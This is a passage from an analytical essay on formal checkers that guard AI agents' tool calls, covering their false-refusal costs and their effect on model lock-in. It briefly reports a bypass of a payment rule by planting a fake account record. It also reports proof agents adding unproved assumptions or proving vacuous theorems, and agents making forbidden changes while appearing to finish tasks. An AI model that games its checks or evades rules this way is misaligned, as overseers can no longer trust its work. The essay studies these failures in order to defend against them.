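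The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. One critic's comment that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real therefore seems mistaken.

#### Where they agree

Ammann recommends the approach for software and for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and she considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The same critic found this frustrating. He thinks supporters cite closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the method is feasible, but powerful near-future AI when they argue that it is important.

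That criticism seems fair when applied to general-purpose AI. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially if they secured critical infrastructure. This may be true, but it depends on how far and how fast people could extend the method, and neither side has much evidence about that.

They disagree much less about software. Dickson supports further work on verifying code, including code for power plants and water treatment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

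### Which objections apply to a refund?

The objection that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world is much weaker here, because an order record and a refund call are already symbols. The checker has the payment instruction itself, so it doesn't need a mathematical model of it. But the proof doesn't cover whether the order record is accurate, so somebody still has to inspect returned goods. If the database shows that a customer has returned a lamp, but the box in the warehouse contains a brick, the checker will correctly approve a refund that the retailer should not pay.

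Dickson's objections about complex models and missing measurements also matter much less. A refund rule needs only a few database fields, which can be complete and exact even though a description of the customer could not be. Both objections apply fully when a rule depends on a prediction, such as whether a message will persuade a customer to cancel an order.

Dickson also argued that AI would not give major help with this kind of safety work until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. The AI-written proof about zlib shows that this was too pessimistic for software. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and he expected modelling and specification to be harder. The error rates for AI-written specifications suggest he was right about specification, even for digital tasks.

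His last objection was that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of us is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. A retailer that runs its own checker can do something simpler: compile the program from the verified source and control who can change it. A retailer that rents a checker as a cloud service usually can't do this and has to trust the provider to run the verified program.

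## What does a checker cost in lost work, delay and upkeep?

A checker can meet every condition of its guarantee and still not be worth using. It blocks some acceptable actions, takes computing time, and needs people to write and update its rules. A firm also loses the value of any work it withholds from the agent because nobody can write rules for that work. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, more precise rules block fewer good actions but take longer to write.

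### Why small error rates matter

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Its checker stops every unsafe call, but it also stops 2 per cent of the safe ones. An average day then brings

$$200 \times 0.001 = 0.2 \text{ real catches} \quad\text{and}\quad 199.8 \times 0.02 \approx 4 \text{ false denials}.$$

At that rate, the checker makes one correct denial and about twenty false ones every five days. Staff who review the denials will find that about 95 per cent are mistakes, and they may start approving the rest without checking.

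The effect on whole tasks is larger, because a single refusal can hold up a task. If a task takes 20 calls and false denials are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33,$$

so the checker interrupts a third of all tasks. To bring this down to 2 per cent of tasks, the firm would have to cut false denials to about 1 in 1,000 safe calls.

False denials are probably not independent, since a faulty rule tends to refuse the same kind of call every time. The checker then interrupts fewer tasks than it would if the denials were independent, but some kinds of task never get done. A task may also still succeed after a refused call. LeanGuard refused hundreds of calls in its customer-service tests, but overall task success fell only slightly.

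### The price of allowing no risk

Koenighofer and colleagues measured the effect of a shield's strictness using a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings. At each step, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. They trained one agent without a shield and others with shields that had risk thresholds of zero, 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps.

The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around a building, and the longer route lowered its final reward. The two looser shields let it fly between the buildings, on a route slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent's. Agents with these looser shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with the zero-risk shield.

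A moderately strict shield therefore helped the agent by keeping it away from routes that were too dangerous to be useful, but a shield that removed the last few per cent of risk made it worse at its job. The looser shields allowed more crashes during training, so an operator who can't accept any crashes might still choose the longer route.

### General rules and specific ones

Rules for language-model agents can also be too broad. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five general rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules fired on 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22 to 38 per cent. The researchers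 didn't rerun the agents with the rules in force, so they measured how often a checker would have stepped in, not how many tasks would have failed.

The rules fired so often largely because of how AgentDojo works. Its users give one instruction at the start and can't reply after that, so they can't approve anything and the rules amount to a ban on risky actions. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work often involves payments, the rules fired on 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose users do reply, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of the recorded conversations examined. A firm whose agent already asks for confirmation should therefore see fewer false alarms than occurred in AgentDojo.

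A more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records, did better at avoiding false alarms but caught fewer attacks. It flagged 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44 per cent for the general rule about payments, and caught 70.0 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 79.2 per cent. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the specific rule also flagged 75 fewer of 700 harmless runs pooled from many models.

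An attacker could get past the first version of the rule by planting a line that looked like an account record, which made the rule treat the attacker as a known recipient. This worked in 94 per cent of the cases the rule would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting only recipients returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, which blocked the planted lines without adding false alarms. Each improvement took more thought about what makes a payment suspicious, so the firm would have to do more specification work to get fewer refusals.

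### Refusing an action because something has changed

An agent may read a record, plan for a while, and act after someone else has changed the record. The simplest protection is to refuse the action if anything has changed, but many changes are harmless. If an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed its checks, a new audit log entry doesn't matter, but a failed check does.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three guards on 16 kinds of operation in a real database. They made a change just before each action took effect. The change was harmless in 1,600 trials per guard. They also tested five hazards that the rules for these operations didn't mention.

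| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Unforeseen hazards stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any tracked data has changed | 100% | 3 of 5 | 0.13 ms |
| Whether the record itself has changed | 80% | 3 of 5 | 0.10 ms |
| Whether the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0.19 ms |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action that the rules covered. One guard refuses whenever the record changes. Its 80 per cent figure depends on the researchers' choice of test cases, because most of their harmless changes altered the record. In a separate test with 16 programs writing to the database at once, the same guard wrongly stopped between 4.8 and 45.5 per cent of all attempts. The rate was higher when a larger share of the background changes was harmless.

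The third guard's results look ideal except on unforeseen hazards. It allowed all five because it checks only the conditions that somebody has written down. In one, the agent deleted a file just after a new job had started to depend on it. The cruder guards stopped three of the five because they react to changes even when nobody has specified why those changes matter.

Once someone has identified a hazard, fixing it can add little delay. Zheng and colleagues added a check for new dependencies and made the deletion wait for any program that was adding one. This stopped every unsafe deletion in their tests and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

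### When the whole agent has to change

CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from untrusted data, seems to lose much more work than these guards. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 66.3 to 43.1 per cent. With Llama 3.3, task success fell from 59.8 to 37.1 per cent.

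Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own design, ToolFence, which also stopped every attack in this test and kept task success at 64.3 per cent with Qwen3-max. Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own system, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap. Li and colleagues also used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles, planning and reading untrusted data, and a stronger planner might have completed more tasks.

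A system can also refuse legitimate work because two of its parts apply different rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a policy checker in front of a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent's commands run. The combination refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, although the policy checker on its own refused none. The checker allowed writing to the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed it only in the current session's folder. Somebody had to make the two lists of allowed locations match, because stricter or looser rules would not have solved the problem.

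A checker can increase the amount of work that gets done. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), four simple checks on an airline agent's actions raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent with GPT-4o mini. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the researchers ran that test only five times and didn't repeat it. The unguarded agents had been making changes that the airline's policy forbids while appearing to finish the job. Blocking such a change gives the agent a chance to complete the task correctly. A firm should therefore compare how many tasks its agent completes properly before and after installing a checker, since counting only refusals could make a useful checker look harmful.

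### How much delay does checking add?

Evaluating a rule takes very little time. Zheng and colleagues' three guards took between 0.10 and 0.19 milliseconds, and a full database transaction with the same protection took 0.68 milliseconds. A language model usually takes seconds to generate its next call, so nobody would notice the added delay.

Delays become noticeable when the checker has to consult a language model. In tests with GPT-4o mini, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that tasks took an average of 6 to 12 seconds with Progent, depending on the type of task, and 34 to 82 seconds with DRIFT, a defence that plans each task, validates the agent's steps and isolates planted instructions. Li and colleagues found that tasks took 12.95 times as long as normal with CaMeL and 1.63 times as long with ToolFence, which consults a model only when its existing permissions don't cover a call.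 A customer waiting in a chat window would probably tolerate ToolFence's delay but not CaMeL's.

Computing a shield in advance takes time roughly in proportion to the number of states, and each new feature multiplies that number. On a grid of 400 cells, one drone has 400 possible positions. Two drones have $400^2 = 160{,}000$ combinations of positions, three have 64 million and four have 25.6 billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, so four drones on a grid this size may already be near the limit.

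Engineers can save a great deal by leaving out features that don't affect safety. Koenighofer and colleagues give temperature and the drone's destination as examples. If the model of two drones also recorded 30 levels of temperature and 400 possible destinations, it would have

$$160{,}000 \times 30 \times 400 = 1.92 \text{ billion}$$

states. Neither feature affects whether the drones collide, so the shield can ignore both and go back to 160,000 states. The agent can still use them to plan its route. But the engineers must be right about which features are irrelevant. If cold weather weakens the battery so much that the drone can't climb out of the way, a shield that ignores temperature may approve a fatal move.

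### Writing rules and keeping them current

The work involved in formal verification has often put firms off. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that seL4, the kernel that protected the helicopter, needed about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. When its developers added a new feature for replying to messages, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. Automated proofs can also fail after a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable. Engineers on a verified authorization engine at AWS reported that such failures got worse as the code grew, until they delayed releases.

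A checker for tool calls avoids much of this work. LeanGuard's theorem holds for every formula in its policy language, so a retailer that changes its refund rule doesn't need a new proof about how the checker evaluates it. Somebody must still review the new rule, and the retailer must update the checker when a tool gains an argument or the database changes. Writing and reviewing the 199 tool descriptions for LeanGuard's second benchmark would take about 100 hours if each took half an hour, before any maintenance.

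A firm can save labour by having a language model write the policy for each task, with fairly good results. *Sapien* (2026) describes such a system, in which agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. When a policy hindered an agent, this was often because the model had written it without seeing the environment the agent would work in, and so had made wrong assumptions about the data or left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

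ToolFence deals with such omissions by letting a separate model grant missing permissions as the task proceeds. In one test under attack, agents completed 44.3 per cent of tasks with this feature, 35.8 per cent without it, and 40.1 per cent with no defence at all. Attacks succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with or without the feature. But the firm now depends on a model's judgement about which permissions to add, and no proof covers that judgement.

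### Work that nobody can specify

Finally, firms may never give the agent tasks that they can't write rules for. This lost work is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up as a refusal.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* suggests how common such tasks might be. The researchers applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 71 of the 301 unsafe records. Most of the harm there comes from what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, false information or somebody's private details, and a rule about the type of action can't detect it.

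A retailer could let an agent issue refunds under a checker but keep complaints with its staff, because there is no formula for whether a reply to an angry customer is fair. It would then lose whatever the agent would have saved on complaints. Dalrymple's original case for gatekeepers required only that safeguarded systems earn more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would, which allows for a loss of almost 95 per cent that few firms would accept.

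### What AI changes

AI has made proofs much cheaper. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting material, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

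By comparison, verifying seL4, which isn't much longer than xv6, took many person-years. But the two projects proved different things. For example, the xv6 theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. The $3,000 also leaves out the researchers' own time, which included writing 6,058 prompts.

The savings on upkeep may matter even more to a firm. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times after changes to xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because a new check in the code had changed the specification. Most updates only had to account for code moving to different addresses, which is easier than adding a feature to seL4, but such tedious repairs used to make verified software expensive to change.

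Prices elsewhere vary widely. *VERITAS* (2026) reports searching for proofs of 244 benchmark theorems at a cost of less than one cent per theorem. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with another AI system would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. That estimate multiplies the number of goals by an average price of $12.60 from benchmark problems, which may be harder or easier than the goals in seL4. A firm should probably measure the cost on a small part of its own system before trusting any of these figures.

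#### Why people still have to read the specification

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the effort needed to trust them. In the xv6 project, for example, the agents at one point had a proof that files would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the disk went back to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover any files that had been saved. The proof checker accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

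On another occasion, an agent changed the operating system's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it hadn't noticed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at writing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to reason with. The agents described the file system in terms of bytes on the disk until the researchers made them use files and directories.

People have much less to read than before. The final theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines, while the whole development has 1.6 million lines. Ammann expects the same pattern elsewhere, with trust depending increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA is paying for tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

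There is less evidence that AI reduces the work of building world models. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing model of the processor and added models of the memory and devices. They ran 77 tests comparing the result with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their model of the disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator sometimes did not. They could find such errors because they had machines to run the tests on, but nobody can run a national supply chain repeatedly to test a model of it.

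AI doesn't remove the difficulty of computing a large shield. Donaldson points out that a clever language model can't make a system's state space smaller. It could help engineers decide which features to leave out, but they would have to check its suggestions.

### When does a checker pay for itself?

The best case for a checker is an agent whose every action now needs a person's approval. Suppose the agent makes $N$ calls a year and each approval costs $h$. The checker can decide a share $q$ of the calls without a person. It wrongly refuses a share $f$ of those, and sorting out each refusal costs $r$. Let $K$ be the yearly cost of the checker, including the work on its rules, and $L$ the extra losses from bad calls that a person would have stopped. The checker pays for itself if

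$$N q\,(h - f r) > K + L.$$

Take the agent with 200 calls a day and let it work 250 days a year, which makes 50,000 calls. Assume that staff cost £30 an hour, an approval takes 30 seconds and a false denial takes five minutes to sort out. Then $h$ is £0.25 and $r$ is £2.50. If the checker can decide 80 per cent of the calls and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of those, it saves

$$40{,}000 \times (0.25 - 0.02 \times 2.50) = £8{,}000$$

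a year. This probably wouldn't pay for the engineer who looks after the rules. But ten agents under the same rules would save £80,000, and the rules would cost little more to maintain. The false-denial rate matters just as much. At 10 per cent, sorting out refusals would cost as much as the approvals did, and the saving would be zero however many agents the firm had.

The term $L$ may be smaller than it looks, because people are not very good at screening requests. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests and that frequent requests lead to fatigue. If staff were already approving nearly everything, a checker could let fewer bad calls through than they did, which would make $L$ negative.

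If the agent already runs without approvals, the checker saves no labour, and its only benefit is the harm it prevents. In this example it would make about 1,000 false denials a year, at a cost of £2,500, and stop 50 unsafe calls. If its upkeep came to £20,000, each unsafe call would have to do at least £450 of damage on average for the checker to be worthwhile. The checker would not be worth the expense for an agent that can only refund £40 lamps, but if the agent can pay the firm's suppliers, stopping a single unsafe payment might cover it.

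## Does wrapping a model loosen lock-in or deepen it?

So far we have treated the agent's model as fixed. But a checker could also make it easier or harder for a firm to switch to another model. To judge which is more likely, we need to know what keeps a firm from switching.

### What a firm would have to do again

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) says that a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment that suits only its current supplier and would have to repeat it for a new one. The retailer's prompts, software connections and staff habits are such investments, as is its safety team's work testing and approving the model.

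Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the costs of learning to use a product from the costs that recur with every switch. A retailer whose staff already know two models can switch between them without retraining anyone, but if its safety team examines every change from scratch, it pays for approval each time. With AI models, even the learning has to be repeated because providers replace the models so often.

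A simple example from the same work shows what the supplier gains. Two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second, and changing sellers in between costs the customer $s$. The prices are then

$$p_1 = c_1 - s, \qquad p_2 = c_2 + s.$$

In the second period, the current supplier can charge almost $s$ more than its rival without losing the customer. Both sellers expect this, so they cut their first-period prices by the same amount to win the customer. Over both periods the customer pays $c_1 + c_2$, just as it would if switching were free. But a retailer two years into its contract has already had the discount and now faces the higher price. Farrell and Klemperer also conclude that in more realistic cases, switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

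### How hard is it to change models?

In March 2026 the US Defense Department gave itself six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, after a dispute about military uses. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, as saying that swapping models was simple. The surrounding work was harder because engineers had to disconnect each integration separately and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

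The head of one contractor estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The move was faster than he expected. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October.

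A determined organisation with a very large budget can therefore leave an entrenched model in about seven months. The cost of the move is unknown. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that military users preferred the newer models, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the move as a success.

Most developers change models simply because the provider withdraws the old one. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for model changes and matched 5,139 to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The typical change was small. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, and agents needed 63. Applications built on a fine-tuned model, which the developer has trained further for a particular task, needed 693 because that training didn't carry over.

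Even so, Kim estimates that developers made 82 per cent of these changes after the provider had shut the old model down. Some hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. One application kept running without its model and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

Only 8 per cent of the changes that named a destination went to a different provider, while 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first. The low share that switched is weak evidence of lock-in, because six lines of code are hardly a barrier and many developers probably just took the successor their provider recommended. Kim's figures also leave out what may be the largest costs for a firm, retraining staff and approving a new model, because public code includes many small projects that do neither.

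Some developers switch readily. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models, demand for a new model rose quickly and settled within weeks. Many applications used several models at once. But developers who choose such a marketplace probably care more than most about being able to switch.

#### Where the work goes

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the software firm Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint faces such a change about once a year. To choose the replacement, it first ruled out models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licences, cost or regional availability. It then compared the rest with the old model on correctness, style, speed and how often they declined to answer.

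The prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Judging the answers was harder. On the firm's own test questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 38 per cent of the answers that people had marked wrong, so Casey and colleagues had to grade a sample by hand to find out how far they could trust the grader.

Other tests also suggest that prompts carry over fairly well, though not reliably. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the search company Tursio moved off an early version of GPT-4, its old prompts passed 98 per cent of its tests on GPT-4.1, and rewritten prompts passed all of them. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another in 49 combinations. Results improved in 31 and got worse in 16. *Surrogate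 Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 per cent on a different task.

The difficulty is finding the few cases that break. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Upgrades that raised the overall score still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3 per cent of the questions. The retailer therefore can't tell from a better benchmark score whether the new model still handles its refunds properly.

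When a firm with serious safety obligations switches models, testing and approving the new one probably takes more work than rewriting code or prompts. A checker could reduce some of the testing and approval work.

### Why a checker could make the next change easier

Because the theorem behind a checker makes no assumptions about the model, it still holds when the retailer changes models. The safety team doesn't have to retest whether someone can trick the new model into refunding a card the policy doesn't allow. Sankar and colleagues used the same LeanGuard policies with five models, although all five were Qwen models and therefore similar. The original purpose of Simplex was also to make upgrades easier.

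How much a checker saves depends on what the firm would otherwise have to repeat:

| Work in changing models | Would a checker on tool calls reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the firm's tools | Slightly, if every model uses the same tools |
| Adjusting prompts | No |
| Retraining staff | Slightly |
| Testing for forbidden actions | Yes, a great deal |
| Testing the quality of answers and decisions | No |
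| Reviewing privacy, licences and hosting | No |

A checker on tool calls would have saved Verint very little work, because its system only answers questions. It would not have saved the Pentagon much either. According to Kahn, the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and Claude could not trigger weapons or anything else in the physical world. A refund agent is a much better candidate for such a checker, because its safety team worries mostly about what the agent might do with the firm's money.

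### Why a checker could make the model harder to leave

A firm that changes models may also have to invest in a new checker. The old checker's rules refer to particular tools, its adapter reads a particular database, and somebody has approved both. The firm can keep all of this if the new model calls the same tools. But if it rents the checker from the company that hosts its model, it may be unable to replace either one without replacing the other.

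Nobody seems to have measured this effect for checkers, but Kim has data on a similar kind of software, a layer that some developers put between their application and its model so that they can change models more easily. Only 3 per cent of the model changes were in applications that already had such a layer. Developers made 70 per cent of those changes after the shutdown, compared with 72 per cent for applications without a layer.

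Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but developers added a median of 20 lines of code in applications with a layer and 8 in those without. Applications with layers are probably larger and more complicated to begin with, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the layers helped. Developers who introduced a layer during the change added a median of 164 lines.

A checker can also remove the reason to switch models. Suppose planted instructions fool the retailer's model in one conversation out of 500. This would normally be a strong argument for paying for a better model. But if a checker stops the forbidden refunds, the better model becomes harder to justify, even if it would also serve customers better.

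A checker can entrench a rented model only until the provider withdraws it, however safe the checker has made it. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can keep using it for as long as it likes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that users of hosted open-weight models often keep calling older versions. A checker is therefore more likely to entrench a model that the firm runs itself.

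A wrapped model that stays in use may not be a good one. With the same LeanGuard rules and explained refusals, the smallest Qwen model completed 45.3 per cent of its customer-service tasks, while the one with 9 billion parameters completed 83.1 per cent. Neither carried out any call that the policy forbids, so a manager who counted only those calls would see no difference between the models. An agent can stay within the rules and still cancel an order when an exchange would have been better, or fail to offer a refund that the customer is owed.

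### What happened when firms wrapped older software

Firms have faced a similar choice with old business software. *A Survey of Legacy System Modernization Approaches* (Comella-Dorda, Wallnau and colleagues, 2000) describes systems that had become too fragile to change but too important to abandon. Replacing such a system meant building a new one from scratch, which might not work as well as the old one, which contained years of testing and business knowledge. The alternative was to wrap the old system in new software with a modern interface.

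One way to do this was screen scraping, in which a program typed into the old text screens and displayed the results in a modern window. It was cheap and quick, and users liked it. But critics called the method "whipped cream on road kill", and maintainers found the old system as inflexible as before.

Component wrapping took more work. Engineers divided the old system's functions into separate units and sent all communication with the system through a single point. They gave each unit its own wrapper, which other programs could call. They could then rewrite one unit at a time without changing its interface or the programs that used it, and eventually replace the entire system.

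Screen scraping and component wrapping both kept the old system running, but only component wrapping gave the firm a practical way to get rid of it. A checker on tool calls is more like component wrapping, because each tool has a defined interface and all calls go through one point. It becomes more like screen scraping if the firm bases the checker's rules on how one model works, such as the order in which it looks things up. The checker might then refuse calls from a different model that does the job correctly in another order.

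Later advice is similar. *Legacy System Evolution* considers replacement the least desirable option in most cases, and recommends replacing a system in stages if it has a clear structure. O'Reilly's *Modernizing Legacy Systems* also recommends an incremental approach. These works explain how wrapping can lead to replacement, but they don't report how many firms completed it. A firm whose wrapped system works well may never start replacing it.

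### How many model changes does it take to pay?

Suppose that changing models takes the retailer 10 staff-days of integration and 30 of safety re-approval. A checker takes 40 days to build and covers 60 per cent of the re-approval, so it saves

$$0.6 \times 30 = 18 \text{ days}$$

per change. Two changes save 36 days, which is slightly less than the checker cost, so it pays for itself at the third.

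The checker also needs upkeep. If this takes 6 days a year and the retailer changes models once a year, the net saving is 12 days a year:

| End of year | Total staff-days gained or lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | −28 |
| 2 | −16 |
| 3 | −4 |
| 4 | +8 |

The checker now pays for itself in the fourth year. In general, if it takes $B$ days to build and $u$ days a year to maintain, and saves $d$ days on each of $n$ changes a year, the time to break even is

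$$T = \frac{B}{nd - u} \text{ years}.$$

If upkeep equals or exceeds the yearly saving on re-approval, that saving never makes up for the work of building the checker. In the example, this happens if the retailer changes models only once every three years, because saving 18 days every three years averages 6 a year. It also happens with yearly changes if the checker covers only 20 per cent of the re-approval. If the retailer has to rebuild the checker after three years, perhaps because of a new payment system, the first one will not have saved as much work as it took to build.

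A checker that makes the old model safe enough to keep can therefore reduce the savings that justified building it. If the retailer used to change models every year but now changes them every three years, it never recovers the checker's cost through cheaper changes. The checker may still be worth having for the harm it prevents.

The checker may also help the retailer get a better price without switching. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple example, a supplier can charge a premium almost as large as the customer's switching cost. The checker cuts the work of switching from 40 staff-days to 22, so the model provider has less room to raise its price. But if the retailer rents the checker and would need 40 days to set up another one, the checker's supplier gains similar power over the price it charges the retailer.

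### How can a firm keep its options open?

#### Open languages and proofs that others can check

A firm can write its rules in a language that several checkers can run. Because the Cedar language is open source, a retailer could in principle move its refund rules from Amazon's service to another Cedar checker. It would still have to connect the new checker to its tools and trusted data, which for some firms would be most of the work. Suppliers may have little interest in making the switch easier. Farrell and Klemperer argue that firms, especially dominant ones, often profit from making their products incompatible with their rivals' products, and they favour public policies that encourage compatibility.

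Approvals are harder to transfer than rules because they depend on other people's trust. In ARIA's new programme thesis, Ammann argues that a proof is useful only if other parties are willing to act on it. Suppose the retailer's bank reviews the refund agent every time the model changes. If the bank could check LeanGuard's proof itself, it would have much less to review.

The bank would also need evidence that the retailer runs the same program that the proof covers, and the retailer might not want to reveal its fraud rules. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods could let others check a certificate without seeing sensitive information, but says they need more work before they suit such systems. For now, this remedy seems likely to help only firms whose banks, insurers or regulators have people who can assess a formal proof.

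#### Expiry dates

To restore the pressure to replace an old model, a firm could approve it only until a fixed date. Kim's data on how developers respond to notice from providers give some idea of how to choose that date. Developers made roughly nine in ten of their changes after the shutdown when Anthropic retired three older models with 60 to 76 days' notice, compared with 13 per cent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building agents. The Assistants API is only one case, though, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

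The date should also be hard to postpone. Google delayed the shutdown of one model by two months, and Kim found no rush to switch models before either the original date or the new one. While the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the dispute would be settled before the deadline.

An expiry date can force the retailer to spend 22 staff-days on a change even when the old model is still the best. The retailer could instead require a comparison with the alternatives on that date, and keep the old model if it performs best. This takes less staff time, but a busy team might renew the approval without comparing the models carefully.

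#### Gradual replacement

With a checker in place, the retailer doesn't have to change models all at once. It can first run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's output, as with a new controller in Simplex, and use the checker to test the calls the new model proposes. It can then hand over one kind of request at a time, starting with order enquiries, then exchanges, then refunds. The rules limit the damage from a bad decision, and the retailer can go back to the old model if the results get worse.

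Xu and Wu's results suggest comparing the models separately on each kind of request, because an overall improvement might hide worse performance on refunds. The checker can't make this comparison alone. If the new model proposes fewer forbidden refunds, it may have better judgement, or it may be refusing refunds that customers are owed, and somebody still has to look at a sample of the conversations to find out which.

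The retailer could also keep both models in use permanently. It would pay for more testing, but its staff would stay familiar with both. Michael described the Pentagon's reliance on a single model as a mistake, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, and the department now uses several. The retailer must start early, though, because it can't run both models once the provider has withdrawn one.

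### Taking routine decisions away from the model

The retailer may not need a language model for every decision. If it can write a complete rule for when a refund is due, an ordinary program can apply it. The model then only has to identify which order the customer means and explain the result. AI can increasingly write such programs and prove them correct, and ARIA's programme now supports this kind of work.

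This takes a more detailed specification than a checker does. A checker might allow any refund up to the price the customer paid, but a program that decides refunds must work out exactly how much to pay for a lamp with a scratched base. Let $f(s)$ be the program's decision when the order and its history are in state $s$, and let $P(s,a)$ mean that the checker's rules permit action $a$ in that state. A proof that

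$$\forall s,\ P(s, f(s))$$

shows that the program never makes a refund the rules forbid. It doesn't show that the customer gets the right amount. For that, somebody must also write down what the right amount is and prove that the program always pays it.

Once a program makes these decisions, the retailer no longer has to test each new model's judgement about them. In the example, each change of model still requires 12 days of re-approval with the checker in place. If the program halves that and takes 20 days to write and review, it will have saved more time than it took by the fourth change. That is rather slow, so the retailer would probably write the program mainly because it is cheaper to run and always treats identical cases the same way.

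The program could eventually become a legacy system too, if the staff who understand its rules leave. But the retailer owns the source code, and no provider can withdraw it. If the retailer keeps the specification up to date, it can have another AI rewrite the program and prove the new version correct.

The retailer still needs a model for customers who describe the wrong order, complain about something no rule mentions, or ask for an exception. Models probably differ most in how well they handle these cases, so the retailer should give such cases the most weight when deciding whether to switch.
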